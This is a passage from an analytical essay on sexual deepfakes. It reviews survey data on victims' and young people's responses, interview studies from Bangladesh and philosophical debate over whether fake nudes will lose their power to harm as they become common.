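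Embarrassment doesn't seem to have faded along with blame. Thorn also asks children who kept an online sexual encounter to themselves why they did so. The share who said they were embarrassed and afraid of being judged rose from 17 percent in 2020 to 45 percent in 2025, while the share who had thought it no big deal fell from 49 to 31 percent. Fewer than 100 children answered this question in 2025, and it covers unwanted messages and requests as well as pictures, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they don't suggest that children have stopped caring.

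The existing trend data point away from acceptance, but they don't measure opinions of fakes directly. Umbach and colleagues suggest a way fakes could reduce blame. People often fault the victim of a leak for having taken the picture, which they can't do when the victim never took one. This may partly explain the American figures, but it can't fully explain them, because blame had already fallen to 38 percent by 2024, when most of the children surveyed had probably never seen a fake nude of anyone they knew.

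### Blame in Bangladesh

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with fifteen women aged 18 to 45, who gave a much bleaker account. One case involved Riya, a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi who was prominent in several voluntary organisations. Some of her peers circulated explicit images with her face edited in, and these soon reached her friends and relatives. People pressed her to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. Riya didn't go to the police because she doubted that they could find the culprits and feared that a complaint would attract reporters.

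Another woman said that when a fake of a girl goes viral, everyone instantly decides she must be "bad", but they excuse a boy because he is "just a boy". A third couldn't imagine raising the subject with her parents because talking to them about sex at all would be shameful, so she would have trouble even telling them the image was fake.

Sultana and colleagues conclude that people blame and punish women even when they know an image is fake. The interviews only partly support this. It isn't clear whether Riya's mother or the student organisations believed the pictures, and an interviewee who works for a charity said that most people she meets don't know such fakes can exist. Some of the punishment may therefore come from people who have been fooled. The clearest evidence concerns the police. One woman said that even if you report a video of yourself as fake, officers "look at you like it's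 your fault" and may ask why you put your photographs online.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common such treatment is in Bangladesh, and all the women had some access to the internet. The researchers also didn't interview women elsewhere for comparison. Blaming the victim is not peculiar to Bangladesh, since a third of American children do it when a real nude leaks. Riya's case stands out because other people could make her lose so much. A student can survive a good deal of gossip if her family and university stand by her, but Riya's own mother wanted her to leave.

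The ten-country survey gives a misleading impression of agreement between societies. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7, with a statement that began, "People shouldn't get upset if someone creates a digitally altered video". National averages ranged only from 1.4 to 1.8. But none of the ten countries is in South Asia, Africa or the Middle East, and respondents gave up nothing by telling a pollster that victims have a right to be upset.

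Only about 4 percent of the survey's written comments blamed victims, but this is also weak evidence. Few respondents wrote a usable comment, and the two researchers who sorted the comments into themes agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. People admit to blaming victims much more often when asked directly, as most respondents did in the 2017 Australian survey.

### What people expect to do and what victims did

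Researchers often ask people in surveys how they would react to a fake nude of themselves, but the answers are a poor guide to what victims do. In its 2024 survey, Thorn asked 1,103 young people who knew of no such image of themselves how they would react, and asked 82 who knew of one what they had done.

| Response | Non-victims who expected to do it | Victims who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 62% | 34% |
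| Report the person to the app or platform | 57% | 35% |
| Block the person | 56% | 48% |
| Report the person to the police | 53% | 21% |
| Tell the school | 42% | 23% |
| Ignore it | 11% | 23% |

With only 82 victims, the small gap for blocking could be due to chance, but the gaps for parents and police are too large to explain that way. The victims and non-victims are different people, and some victims may have dealt with a milder incident than the non-victims imagined. Still, the pattern makes sense, because blocking someone takes a few seconds and requires no explanation, while telling a parent or a police officer means describing the picture and perhaps showing it.

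About half of the teenage victims told a parent or relative, compared with 15 percent of those aged 18 to 20, though each group had fewer than 50 victims.

### Taking photographs down

The oldest advice to women about faked nudes is to be careful who gets their photograph. The *Ladies' Home Journal* gave it in 1890, and the Bangladeshi police officers gave a harsher version. Several of the women Sultana and colleagues interviewed had followed the advice by limiting who could see their posts or by not posting recognisable pictures. Others thought this was pointless or required giving up too much. One had locked her social media profile but could still find her photographs through Google. Another, who travels often, called her accounts a digital diary and said she couldn't stop doing what she loves.

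When women restrict who can see their photographs, they probably prevent some fakes, since men on X mostly asked Grok to alter pictures already visible to them there. The restriction does little against a classmate, who can use a yearbook photo or take a new picture. Women who do this also give up part of their public life because of what someone else might do.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people have taken this step. Thorn's list of possible responses didn't include removing photographs or making an account private. The evidence that fakes cause women to go offline comes mainly from interviews and individual victims, such as those Ding and colleagues describe. It shows that some women withdraw, but not how many or for how long.

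The closest measurement of changed behaviour again concerns real nudes. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 13 percent of children who had never sent a nude of themselves had considered it. This group's most common reason for not sending one was fear that it would leak. The share of teenagers who had sent one fell from 15 percent in 2019 to 11 percent. Not sending nudes protects teenagers from leaks but not from nudify tools, which can make fake nudes from clothed photos.

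### Classmates and schools

A fake nude does most of its damage at school if classmates pass it around, so how they react matters as much as what the maker does. In 2025, 16 percent of the children Thorn surveyed said someone had shown or sent them a nude of another young person without that person's knowledge. The question didn't distinguish real pictures from fakes, and the children may not have known which they were seeing.

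Most of the reactions Thorn quotes are negative. Several children were shocked or disgusted, and a few felt sorry for the person in the picture. A 17-year-old girl "felt guilty for seeing it and sad for the girl", and a boy of the same age deleted the picture immediately. Another 17-year-old boy, who was sent a picture he hadn't asked for, said "it made me wonder if this was normal". He hadn't yet decided, and what his friends did next might have swayed him either way. Thorn asked these children how they felt but not whether they had warned the victim or told a teacher, so even those who felt sorry for her may have done nothing.

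Thorn found only 24 young people in 2024 who admitted making fakes, but they also show how much friends matter. One wanted revenge on a bully and another was curious. An 18-year-old woman said she made hers on a dare, which works only if the people watching are likely to be impressed.

Schools can punish pupils who make or share these images, but they often don't find out. Fewer than a quarter of victims had reported the person responsible to their school, and among girls and women it was 18 percent. Ignorance of the rules seems to be a smaller problem. In the 2024 survey, 80 percent of young people already believed it was illegal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor.

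## Will fake nudes lose their power to harm?

Most people in these surveys had known for a few years at most that fake nudes were easy to make. Some philosophers expect attitudes to soften once people have had more time to adjust. They think people will calm down because they stop believing what they see, whereas in the privacy panic cycle people calm down because they discover a technology's benefits.

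### The optimists' argument

Viola and Voto (2021), in *La diffusione non consensuale di contenuti intimi ai tempi dei deepfake*, call their forecast an optimistic counter-prophecy. They start from the special trust people place in photographs. As the philosopher Kendall Walton observed in 1984, a photograph of Mr X in bed with Mrs Y is far more useful to a blackmailer than a sketch of the same scene.

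Viola and Voto compare this trust with two old views about believing what other people tell us. Thomas Reid thought we may believe a speaker unless we have some reason for doubt, while David Hume wanted independent grounds for belief first. Most people treat photographs as Reid would because they assume that something stood in front of the lens. Viewers could safely assume this when only a camera could produce a photographic-looking image. As fakes spread, the assumption becomes unsafe, and Viola and Voto expect people to move towards Hume's rule.

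Viola and Voto suspect that the attraction of leaked nudes lies less in how the pictures look than in a feeling of intimacy with a real person. They cite a study of websites that publish such pictures, in which about a fifth of the pictures came with details such as the victim's first name or age. They also use Walton's example of a Chuck Close self-portrait that looks like a photograph but is a painting. People who discover this feel less "in contact with" Close, and if the picture were a nude, the discovery would probably also make them feel less embarrassed.

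If photographs in general lose this effect, authentic leaks should lose it too. Viola and Voto (2023), in *Designed to abuse?*, predict that leaked images will appeal much less to the people who spread them, who will then probably spread fewer. They call this "qualified optimism". In the Italian essay, they insist that victims still need legal protection because people will take a long time to change how they interpret photographs. They imagine someone thirty years from now who sends a nude to a partner and worries less about a leak than about whether the partner will believe the picture is real.

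The philosopher Thomas Wells goes further, arguing that once everyone knows fakes are trivial to make, nobody should infer anything from one or be especially upset by it. This is partly a claim about how people ought to react, so victims' distress today doesn't refute it. Viola and Voto, by contrast, make a prediction, which could prove false.

In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, Crippen is more cautious than either. He expects some of the harm to fade as people stop experiencing fakes as photographs, but thinks they will still regard some fakes as wrongful invasions of privacy.

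### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a forum has 100 authentic intimate images and 100 fakes, and nobody can tell them apart by looking. Any one picture has a 50 percent chance of being authentic. If nudify tools then spread and the number of fakes rises to 9,900, that chance falls to 1 percent. An employer who comes across a nude of a job applicant would then learn practically nothing from it.

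The forecast therefore deals best with the harm of false belief. Blackmail should become harder too. In the Italian essay, Viola and Voto discuss an email that one of them received in April 2020 from a supposed hacker, who claimed to have filmed the recipient through a webcam during visits to pornographic sites and demanded $2,000 in bitcoin within 24 hours. They point out that in a world full of fakes, hardly anyone would take this threat seriously. Even if the hacker did have a video and sent it out, the victim could say it was a forgery.

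But blackmail has also become easier to attempt. Someone who can produce a thousand fakes in an afternoon makes money even if only one person in a thousand pays. The gang of 1905 expected to be paid for trick photographs even though newspapers were already telling readers that photographs could not be trusted. A 16-year-old who receives such a threat may not want to rely on her classmates to conclude that the picture is probably fake.

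The falling percentage of authentic images also hides growth in the total number of pictures. The forum still has its 100 authentic images, but it has grown from 200 pictures to 10,000. Total harm would fall only if the average harm per picture fell by more than 98 percent. The evidence so far is against the hope that people will stop making fakes once nobody believes them. CFake attracted a large following despite having the word "fake" in its name. Viola and Voto make their prediction only about images that seem real. That is a reasonable way to limit an essay, but it leaves out openly fake pornography, a large trade that never depended on viewers believing the images were real.

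Doubt about nude pictures in general protects a woman much less against someone who plainly knew her, because people rarely see a picture without other information. Suppose there are 100 authentic images and 9,900 fakes, and that convincing messages between the woman and a former boyfriend accompany half of the authentic images but only one in 100 of the fakes. Then 50 authentic images and 99 fakes come with such messages, so a picture that has them is authentic about one time in three.

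Two other cases at the start of Viola and Voto's essay illustrate this. In 2018 a nursery teacher near Turin lost her job after her former boyfriend shared intimate pictures of her in his football group chat and parents complained. General scepticism might have given her employer a reason to keep her on, but it would hardly have affected the men in the chat, who presumably knew he had been her boyfriend. In March 2021 a 17-year-old put up intimate pictures of his 13-year-old former girlfriend in the streets of a town near Salerno, with text meant to degrade her. Doubts about whether the pictures were real would have done very little to reduce the harm to her. Viola and Voto return only to the email when they explain how disbelief would help victims.

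### Do known fakes damage a reputation?

If Wells is right about what people will know, viewers will eventually realise that every fake nude is fabricated. English judges have already considered whether an image that viewers know is fake can damage someone's reputation. In *Charleston v. NGN* (1995), the makers of a pornographic computer game had put the faces of two television actors on other people's bodies. A newspaper printed the pictures with an article that made clear they were fake and criticised the game. The actors sued for libel and lost, because they conceded that the article as a whole didn't defame them and the judges refused to consider readers who had looked only at the pictures. This is close to Wells's reasoning, since someone who knows that a picture is fake has learned nothing bad about the person in it.

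Keren-Paz suggests, however, that associating a woman with a sexual scene can affect how people see her even if they know the scene is invented. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as the sentence saying that she did. He also cites a 2025 study in which satire lowered people's opinion of its target more than direct criticism did.

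Wegner tested sentences and the later study tested satire, so neither shows how fake nudes affect viewers. Both also measured reactions to only one or a few messages. The association a fake creates at first might not form once viewers have seen hundreds of fakes of hundreds of women.

Keren-Paz's main example is a leaflet for a rock concert in Israel in January 2015. It showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. Keren-Paz considers the armband a vile but fair attack, since someone could honestly believe her politics were fascist. He objects to the nudity because it had nothing to do with her views and used her sex to humiliate her. He compares it to unfair competition, in which a firm loses customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its goods. By the same reasoning, when a politician loses votes because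 of a fake nude, the loss is unfair to her and to the people who agree with her.

Shaked's career doesn't seem to have suffered. She became a minister a few months later, and her spokesperson's only response was to wish the publishers good mental health. Keren-Paz acknowledges that the case is unusual because it didn't set off a wave of harassment.

The stronger objection concerns free speech. No one takes a known fake as fact, so it resembles an opinion or a joke. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights found that Austria had violated freedom of expression by siding with a politician whose face appeared in an obscene artwork. Keren-Paz is not certain that privacy law should cover known fakes. He would allow crude sexual parody of Donald Trump but not of Shaked, because he thinks Trump's own sexual conduct invites it. Judges would then have the awkward task of deciding whose sex life is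 open to ridicule.

### Consent and authority

Benn avoids these uncertainties by holding that making a sexual image of someone without consent wrongs that person, whatever its effects.

This argument holds even if Viola and Voto are right. Benn argues that the subject is recognisable in the picture and also has a "material connection" to it, because a photograph records the person in front of the camera. Elizabeth Barrett Browning, writing soon after the invention of photography, valued photographs for this "sense of nearness" as well as for the likeness. Viola and Voto expect viewers to lose the sense of nearness. But a man who runs a colleague's photograph through a nudify tool has still used a photograph of her, and she is still recognisable in the result, even if everyone who sees it is indifferent.

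Benn's appeal to recognisability also applies to an obscene cartoon of a politician, since people can recognise its subject, yet many who condemn fake nudes would defend the cartoon. The argument also shows that the maker wrongs someone, but not how seriously. An optimist could accept all of it and still predict that women will come to see a fake nude as they would a rude drawing, as offensive but not worth worrying about.

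Kirkpatrick's objection based on authority also holds when nobody believes the picture is real, because the maker has still used a person's features as raw material. He also argues that sexism can't fully explain the wrong. He suspects most people would think the maker of a secret pornographic fake had wronged its subject even if the subject were a rich, white, heterosexual man.

He distinguishes this from artistic depiction and private fantasy, which he permits, and describes the wrong as the "algorithmic conscription" of someone's identity. It isn't obvious why the algorithm should matter. Le Grange Brown, the New York photographer accused in 1888, allegedly used portraits of society women as literal raw material, and those women seem to have had the same complaint. The account may also be too broad. Someone who puts a friend's face on a dancing cartoon character without asking has also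 used the friend's features as raw material, but few people would call that a serious wrong. If the difference is that one picture is sexual, then authority explains only part of the objection.

### Humiliation without deception

Mahr describes sexual deepfakes as "visual coercion", meaning the use of images to force a scenario onto someone's identity. The maker shows the woman, and anyone watching, that he can make her appear however he likes. He doesn't need to fool anybody, and Mahr thinks an obvious fake displays the maker's power especially clearly, because he can attach a degrading fiction to her in public and she can't stop him.

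Mahr and Keren-Paz both use the example of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In 2018 somebody circulated a fabricated sexual video of her in retaliation for her outspoken work. Mahr writes that few people believed it was real, but it brought her a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Ayyub went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted online and censored herself "quite a bit out of necessity".

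This is probably the best single case against Wells, but it isn't conclusive. Keren-Paz relies on Ayyub's remark that she could tell the woman in the video wasn't her. But strangers didn't know her body, and nobody can say how many of the people who threatened her thought the video was real. Few people had heard of deepfakes in 2018. The threats would also have been frightening without a video, so it is hard to separate their effect from the video's.

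Mahr's account fits people who make fakes to punish or silence someone. It fits less well when a man makes a fake for his own use and never tells anyone, since he can't coerce a woman who doesn't know the picture exists. Kirkpatrick's account fits that case better.

Optimists could also argue that humiliation needs an audience, and that if someone has made a fake of every pupil in a school, one more may attract little interest. This is partly right, since insults do lose force with repetition. But the pupils wouldn't share the burden equally, because most makers target girls. Greater numbers of fakes also may not make them harmless, since many together could cause harms that a single one doesn't. Rini and Cohen describe "panoptic gaslighting", in which a person faces so many fabrications of herself that they undermine her memory and sense of identity. They present this as the most speculative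 of the harms they discuss, and nobody has shown that it happens.

### Has easy fakery ever destroyed trust in photographs?

Viola and Voto's forecast depends on people losing trust in photographs, which others have predicted before. In 1869 William Mumler stood trial in New York over his "spirit photographs", which seemed to show ghosts beside his customers. Afterwards the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It worried about the effect on "private reputations". In 1985 the *Whole Earth Review* put a faked picture of a flying saucer on its cover and announced that digital retouching meant "the end of photography as evidence of anything".

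In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) uses this history to argue that trust in photographs never depended on their being hard to fake. He follows the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks people still trust news photographs because journalists regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote compares a photograph to a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, usually without knowing who they are. Someone who believes a press photograph likewise relies on photographers and editors to follow certain rules. Trust can survive easier fakery if enough people keep to those rules.

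If that is right, Viola and Voto have left something out. They trace trust to beliefs about how cameras work, so they expect it to fall when software can imitate a camera. In his shorter essay for Cardiff University, Habgood-Coote calls the American illustrated papers of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model for a world full of fakes. The widespread manipulation in those papers was followed by professional rules against faking, rather than the general scepticism about newspaper photographs that it should have produced among readers.

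This evidence shows what photographers decided to allow, but not what readers believed, which no polls measured at the time. Habgood-Coote also wrote when making a convincing deepfake took considerable skill. Now anyone with a phone can make one, and nobody can discipline all of those people the way a profession can discipline a few hundred photographers.

His argument may help the optimists on intimate images. Viewers have some reason to trust a press photographer, who can lose his job for faking a picture, but they have nobody to rely on when a man posts a nude on an anonymous forum, because he belongs to no profession and risks no reputation. People could therefore stop believing anonymous nudes while still believing news photographs. Viola and Voto would then be wrong about photographs in general but right about many of the pictures that concern them. Pictures from an acquaintance are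 different, because the recipient may believe the sender even without trusting photographs in general.

Even if nobody believes fake nudes are real, viewers might still associate them with the women they depict. Crippen describes showing people two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him, and asking who was in each. People said Jesus for the paintings, but for the stills they mostly tried to name the actors. Crippen takes this as a sign that people think a photograph shows whoever was in front of the camera. But the result is also a problem for those who expect fake nudes to lose their power to harm, including Crippen, because people named Jesus in the paintings even though another man had probably modelled for the body. If viewers come to see fake nudes as something like paintings, they will presumably still name the woman whose face they recognise.

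### When people dismiss real abuse as fake

Viola and Voto count it as an advantage that the victim of a real leak will be able to call the picture a forgery, but a man who secretly filmed her will be able to make the same claim. If 99 out of 100 pictures were fake, a viewer who assumed that all of them were would be wrong about the one real picture, which shows a woman whom someone filmed or betrayed.

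The philosopher Regina Rini, whose work Habgood-Coote discusses, thinks recordings act as a "backstop" for what people say, because they let others check a disputed story and discourage lying by people who fear a recording might turn up. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), also treats the loss of confidence in video as a serious threat to knowledge. Fallis and the optimists agree that people will believe recordings less, but disagree about whether that is good. The answer probably depends on whose recording it is, since the same disbelief that helps a woman whose former boyfriend has leaked a video hurts a woman whose only proof that he attacked her is a video.

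English law punishes upskirting more severely than making a synthetic intimate image, so a man caught with a real upskirting picture has a motive to claim that software made it. Police could check his phone for the original file. Crippen adds that courts already check disputed recordings, and that a video too doubtful to use as evidence could still give detectives a lead. A head teacher or an employer has no such resources and may decide that nobody can know whether a picture is real.

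Under some laws, it matters less whether an image is real. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty covers both authentic images and convincing forgeries, so a victim doesn't have to prove which hers is. Her family and colleagues may still want to know. *There is nothing fake about the harm*, a study of victims' experiences, links their distress to worries about their credibility and to the burden of showing that the images were artificial. Rini and Cohen consider being forced to dispute a fake a harm in itself.

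General disbelief would relieve some of this pressure, because people would assume the picture was fake before she said anything. But if everyone whose real picture leaks followed Viola and Voto's suggestion and called it a forgery, listeners could no longer learn anything from a denial. A woman shown in a fake that matches her tattoo or comes with plausible messages would then have trouble persuading anyone that it isn't real.

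### What each side should expect to see

Benn and Kirkpatrick object to making the image, whatever its effects, so they could hold their position even if fake nudes lost their power to harm. But the optimists disagree with Keren-Paz and Mahr about things researchers could observe.

| What to observe | If the optimists are right | If Keren-Paz and Mahr are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to a labelled fake | People mind it less as fakes become common | The label still makes little difference |
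| Victims whose audience knew the picture was fake | Their distress declines over the years | Their distress stays high |
| Leaks of authentic images | People share fewer of them | People keep sharing them to humiliate |
| Blackmail with fakes | Fewer victims pay | Victims still pay to avoid the humiliation |

Only the first of these has much evidence behind it, and that evidence favours the critics. Kugler and Pace found that labelling pornographic deepfakes as fake did not soften people's judgement of them. But they published in 2021, when few people had seen a fake of anyone they knew. Repeating their experiment now would help show whether familiarity changes the result.

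The second would be more informative, because it concerns victims rather than onlookers. Researchers would have to compare victims whose fakes fooled nobody with victims whose fakes fooled someone. If the first group recovered much faster, then much of the harm comes from people believing the fakes, and the optimists have reason for hope. If the two groups suffered about equally, more disbelief wouldn't help victims much.

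Viola and Voto's thirty-year timeline runs until about 2051, so unhappy victims in 2026 don't prove them wrong. But if their mechanism works, some effect should appear well before then, first among people who have seen the most fakes, such as students at schools where nudify tools are common.

Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, warn that easy-to-use tools, the normalisation of sexualising people without consent and a tendency to minimise the harm could all hinder prevention. Victims in such a climate might keep quiet because they expect no sympathy, so what they do with their own photographs would be better evidence than whether they complain. If fake nudes lose their power to harm, we would expect women who took their pictures down or locked their accounts to start posting publicly again, even though the tools are still available.
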